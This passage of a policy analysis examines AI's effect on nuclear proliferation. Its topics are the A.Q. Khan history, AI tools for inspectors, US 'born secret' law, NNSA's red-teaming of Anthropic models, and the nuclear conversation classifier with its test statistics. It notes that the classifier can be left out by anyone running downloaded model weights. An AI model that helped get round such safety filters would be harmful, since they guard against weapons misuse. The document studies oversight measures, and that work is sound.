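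Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco to Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Montgomery cites an estimate in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler one themselves took two on average. Western intelligence agencies could also track the shared parts. North Korea did better because it chose a superior design and moved quickly to make the parts at home, although its first nuclear test used plutonium.

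Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is general-purpose and commercial, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. This is a good argument that states could adopt AI, but a weaker one that a government could reorganize a secret nuclear programme around it. That matters because bad management was much of the problem in Libya and Iran.

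The Khan case is an imperfect guide to AI for other reasons. Unlike a set of plans, a model can answer questions, such as why a part keeps failing. AI advice also leaves no shipments to intercept. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, point out that a developer cannot monitor how people use an open model, such as China's DeepSeek, on local hardware. But a confident wrong answer could waste as much time as a faulty blueprint, especially if the staff lack the experience to notice the error.

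Kemp's own work challenges both sides. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If he is right, AI adds little to their ability to enrich uranium, and most of the states that could build a bomb have held back for political reasons. The remaining technical difficulty is running a research and development programme, which he thinks held back Libya and possibly Iraq. AI agents that can manage long engineering projects might help with this, but they are unlikely to end rivalry between government departments or fear of reporting failure.

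Kemp also thinks secret centrifuge programmes are enormously difficult to detect, which undermines the assumption that detectors start with a 30-point lead. A smaller lead would raise the risk in Allison and Herzog's model, but AI would account for less of it. Montgomery is more optimistic about detection. He notes that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges, and that analysts probably discovered North Korea's Kangson enrichment site partly through its heat.

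### AI for inspectors

AI can also help those trying to detect a hidden programme. Pan and Cheng report that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has used it for years to monitor foreign nuclear activities and is developing tools to find covert fissile material production and illicit purchases. Two US national laboratories are building a model that looks for unusual patterns in data from reprocessing plants, to alert IAEA inspectors to possible diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA also thinks AI could help review footage from its surveillance cameras. Other tools could help customs officers and exporters recognize controlled goods.

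Some of these uses apply only to sites that inspectors already know about, because a secret plant has no IAEA cameras and sends the agency no operating data. Finding a secret plant depends more on satellite images, purchasing records and intelligence, and the evidence that AI helps there is mixed. Montgomery mentions failed attempts to spot known proliferation risks by applying machine learning to open news articles. He also warns that states can learn from better satellite imagery which kinds of building are easy to find. None of these papers measures how much AI improves the odds of discovering a hidden programme, so the growth of D is as uncertain as the growth of P.

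How quickly detection tools are adopted may matter as much as their technical quality. Allison and Herzog say promising detection algorithms can sit unused for years because of disputes over sovereignty, commercial secrecy and slow validation. Pan and Cheng think companies lack a financial reason to build such tools. They propose taxing AI products according to their weapons risk, with credits for developers who contribute to detection or other nonproliferation work.

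The model assumes that hiding improves smoothly while detection improves only through occasional upgrades, but a secret weapons programme is a government bureaucracy too. Bajema and Zarka expect institutional inertia and poor coordination between AI specialists and nuclear engineers to slow or even derail such projects. If proliferators also adopt AI in slow, irregular steps, hiding would overtake detection later than the model suggests, and inspectors would have more time to deploy their own tools.

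## Whether only governments with classified data can judge the risk

People outside the weapons laboratories often cannot tell whether a model's answer to a weapons question is correct, because the facts needed to check it are secret. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and Anthropic says the sensitivity of the information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Both statements rest on the argument that some steps toward a weapon depend on secret facts that companies don't have, so public tests miss those steps. If that is right, only a government with classified data can judge how much a model helps.

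That conclusion also holds only if the secret steps determine the answer, which is more likely for a state than for a terrorist group. Wier and Bunn, using public sources, thought a capable group with enough material might well build a crude device. A state that wants a reliable weapon for its missiles needs facts that other states have kept secret.

Outsiders can set an upper limit on part of the terrorist risk without classified data. Help with building a device cannot raise a group's chance of success above its chance of getting fissile material, whatever cleared testers find out about a model's knowledge of weapons. This limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the group's chance of getting the material, and it does not apply to a state that makes its own.

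### Restricted Data

In the United States, the main legal barrier is a category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the "born secret" doctrine, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without seeing a government document.

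Courts have not settled how far the doctrine binds private citizens. In 1979 the government obtained a court order barring the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together largely from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

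Under the doctrine, a model that correctly worked out a secret step from public physics could produce Restricted Data. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, for example, used only unclassified information, yet most of the results are still secret. An AI developer's staff probably wouldn't recognize Restricted Data in a model's output, and a good set of test questions about secret steps, with the right answers, would itself be secret.

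However, if the government can run a company's model on secure government computers, the company does not have to hold the secrets. NNSA, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has done this with Anthropic's models.

### What the testers have published

In December 2024, OpenAI concluded that its o1 model could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. It reported this in the model's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and the tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI used only unclassified information, which it said limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because later models are far more capable, but the limitation still applies to any company testing alone.

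In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's models, deliberately trying to draw harmful output from them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Its national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, said the federal government had unique expertise for evaluating certain national security risks. Wendin Smith of NNSA called such testing a national security imperative. AI companies were competing for government contracts, and the pilot could lead to work with other agencies. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to value the partnership whatever NNSA found, though this does not show that the tests were weak.

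Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, that it did not publish NNSA's results, and that NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. Readers therefore cannot tell whether NNSA found the models useless to a weapons builder, a serious problem that Anthropic then fixed, or something in between.

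Anthropic has since written less about the subject in its system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had weapons evaluations only for chemistry and biology. Anthropic said that outside groups, including government organizations, had tested the model in areas that included CBRN, but gave no separate nuclear result. The September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also lists weapons evaluations only for chemistry and biology. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

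This change came after Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its voluntary thresholds in February 2026. It reflects what the company decided to report on, and is not evidence that testers found no nuclear risk. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) is only slightly better evidence. It covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and none of the areas it covers is nuclear. But the report presents only a selection of cases, and a government might ask a company not to disclose a nuclear one.

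Anthropic's September card shows how much a developer can publish about a sensitive subject, in this case biology. It includes the scale experts used to rate the model's help, their individual ratings and the kinds of mistake the model made. The median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Ratings like these don't reveal how to make a weapon. US secrecy law is stricter for nuclear weapons, but it is hard to see why NNSA could not release a similar score.

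### Whether the testing survived

NNSA's testing may have ended in 2026. In late February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 4. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. Before the dispute, Anthropic had hoped to expand its work with the department and had cited its nuclear project with NNSA as an example of their collaboration.

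The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes recent joint work by Anthropic and US agencies to look for security flaws, which suggests that the February order did not end all testing. But that work concerned cybersecurity, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear tests continued.

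The same article reports that Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 to set up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, so leaving the judgement to government means relying on a company's consent and on its relations with the current administration, at least for models whose weights are private.

### The nuclear classifier

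The main public product of NNSA's work with Anthropic is a nuclear classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into concerning and benign. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

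After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts generated from NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* (2025). NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

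The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because its only errors were missed concerning prompts, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. There were a little over 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been benign. A classifier that normally flags 3% of benign prompts would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none in a sample that small.

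Small error rates matter because concerning conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the concerning conversations but also flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Anthropic found that its classifier raised false alarms in real use, for example when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rates for that traffic.

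The classifier may be good at flagging concerning questions, but the 96% figure measures its agreement with expert labels, not whether Claude's answers would have helped anyone. An expert could rightly label a question concerning even if the model's answer was wrong, or if the same answer was in a university library. A weapons programme could also get useful help from answers to engineering questions that look harmless.

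The classifier also doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download. It works on conversations that pass through a developer's servers, and someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but this would mainly help those that host their own models. Governments have an advantage in testing downloadable models, because they can put one on a classified system without asking its developer. NNSA (2026) announced such a system in June, a cloud environment for Secret and Restricted Data set up with Amazon Web Services.

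### The critics

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the exercise proves little. In WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), she compared Anthropic's promise to a magic trick and called it security theatre. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she argued, the classifier has nothing to protect. NNSA's tests would also be inconclusive, because a model that fails to produce dangerous answers may lack the data, and its failure does not show that the testers asked the right questions.

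She is right that a clean result is poor evidence of thorough testing, and this is a problem for a classifier based on those tests. It matters less for judging the model itself, because a model that lacks the necessary data still cannot help. NNSA is also well placed to notice if a later model begins to work out secret steps from public information. That possibility is the best reply to the claim that the classifier has nothing to protect, although nobody has published evidence of a model doing this.

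Khlaaf also said the classifier is far from nuclear safeguarding in the legal and technical sense. A filter on conversations cannot replace inspections of nuclear material, but Anthropic has not proposed that it should.

She also worries about giving sensitive national security data to private companies that face little regulation. Anthropic says this arrangement avoided that because the red-teaming took place in a secure environment and NNSA shared only a list it had cleared for the purpose. The worry would be more justified if a laboratory asked a company to train a model on Restricted Data, because such a model would be much more useful to a thief than any public one.

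Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, took a middle view in the same WIRED article. He didn't find current models very worrying in most cases but thought it prudent to prepare, because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risks it had in mind. He also warned that secrecy requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into a classifier.

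Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that much of its safety work builds systems to identify and reduce future risks, and that the classifier is an example. This is a reasonable defence of building the classifier early, but it also means that the classifier's existence is not evidence that Claude was dangerous in 2025. The response also does not answer Stephenson's request, because a company can describe a future risk in general terms, such as who might use the model and for which stage of a weapons effort, without revealing secrets.

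### What outsiders can judge

The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position between leaving all assessment to governments and trusting public tests. It holds that outsiders can assess the risk to fissile material without knowing any weapons secrets. Experts told the Forum that progress on nuclear risk was difficult without highly classified information, and it concluded that researchers could avoid this problem by studying the security of nuclear materials and facilities instead.

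Much of this information is secret too. The Forum itself says that security procedures, weaknesses at facilities and threat scenarios are often sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. It says that without these details, developers will struggle to understand how harm could occur, design good tests or set meaningful thresholds. NNSA could fill only some of the gaps, because operators and regulators in many countries hold the details of their own sites.

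Outsiders can still learn a good deal from comparisons. In Amazon's experiment with smuggling plans, experts scored plans that people had written with and without a model. They could judge whether the model had improved the plans without knowing any weapons secrets. Their estimates of a plan's real chance of success were much less reliable, because success depends on guards, sensors and police work that they could not fully know about. The middle position therefore holds better for whether a model improves an attacker's planning than for how likely an attack is to succeed. The Forum hopes to develop more tests that use no sensitive information.

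Governments also have gaps in what they know. Herzog and colleagues point out that developers tend to learn of a serious risk well before any government or international body can act on it, but that the companies have often not restricted models that make them money. They call for a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

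The Asilomar Process is an attempt to start one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research centre, launched it at a meeting in California on April 8 and 9, 2026. More than 100 experts attended, including people from governments, the national laboratories and AI companies. The conference secretariat later adopted seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security, one of which is that AI governance should strengthen nonproliferation. The secretariat describes them as a first statement that sets an agenda for further work.

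Members of such a forum who lack security clearances could not check a model's answer about a secret step, but they could identify capabilities that deserve a classified test and ask publicly whether anyone had run one. It is less certain that governments would answer. The final draft of the outcome document from the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left out specific language on AI-related nuclear risks.
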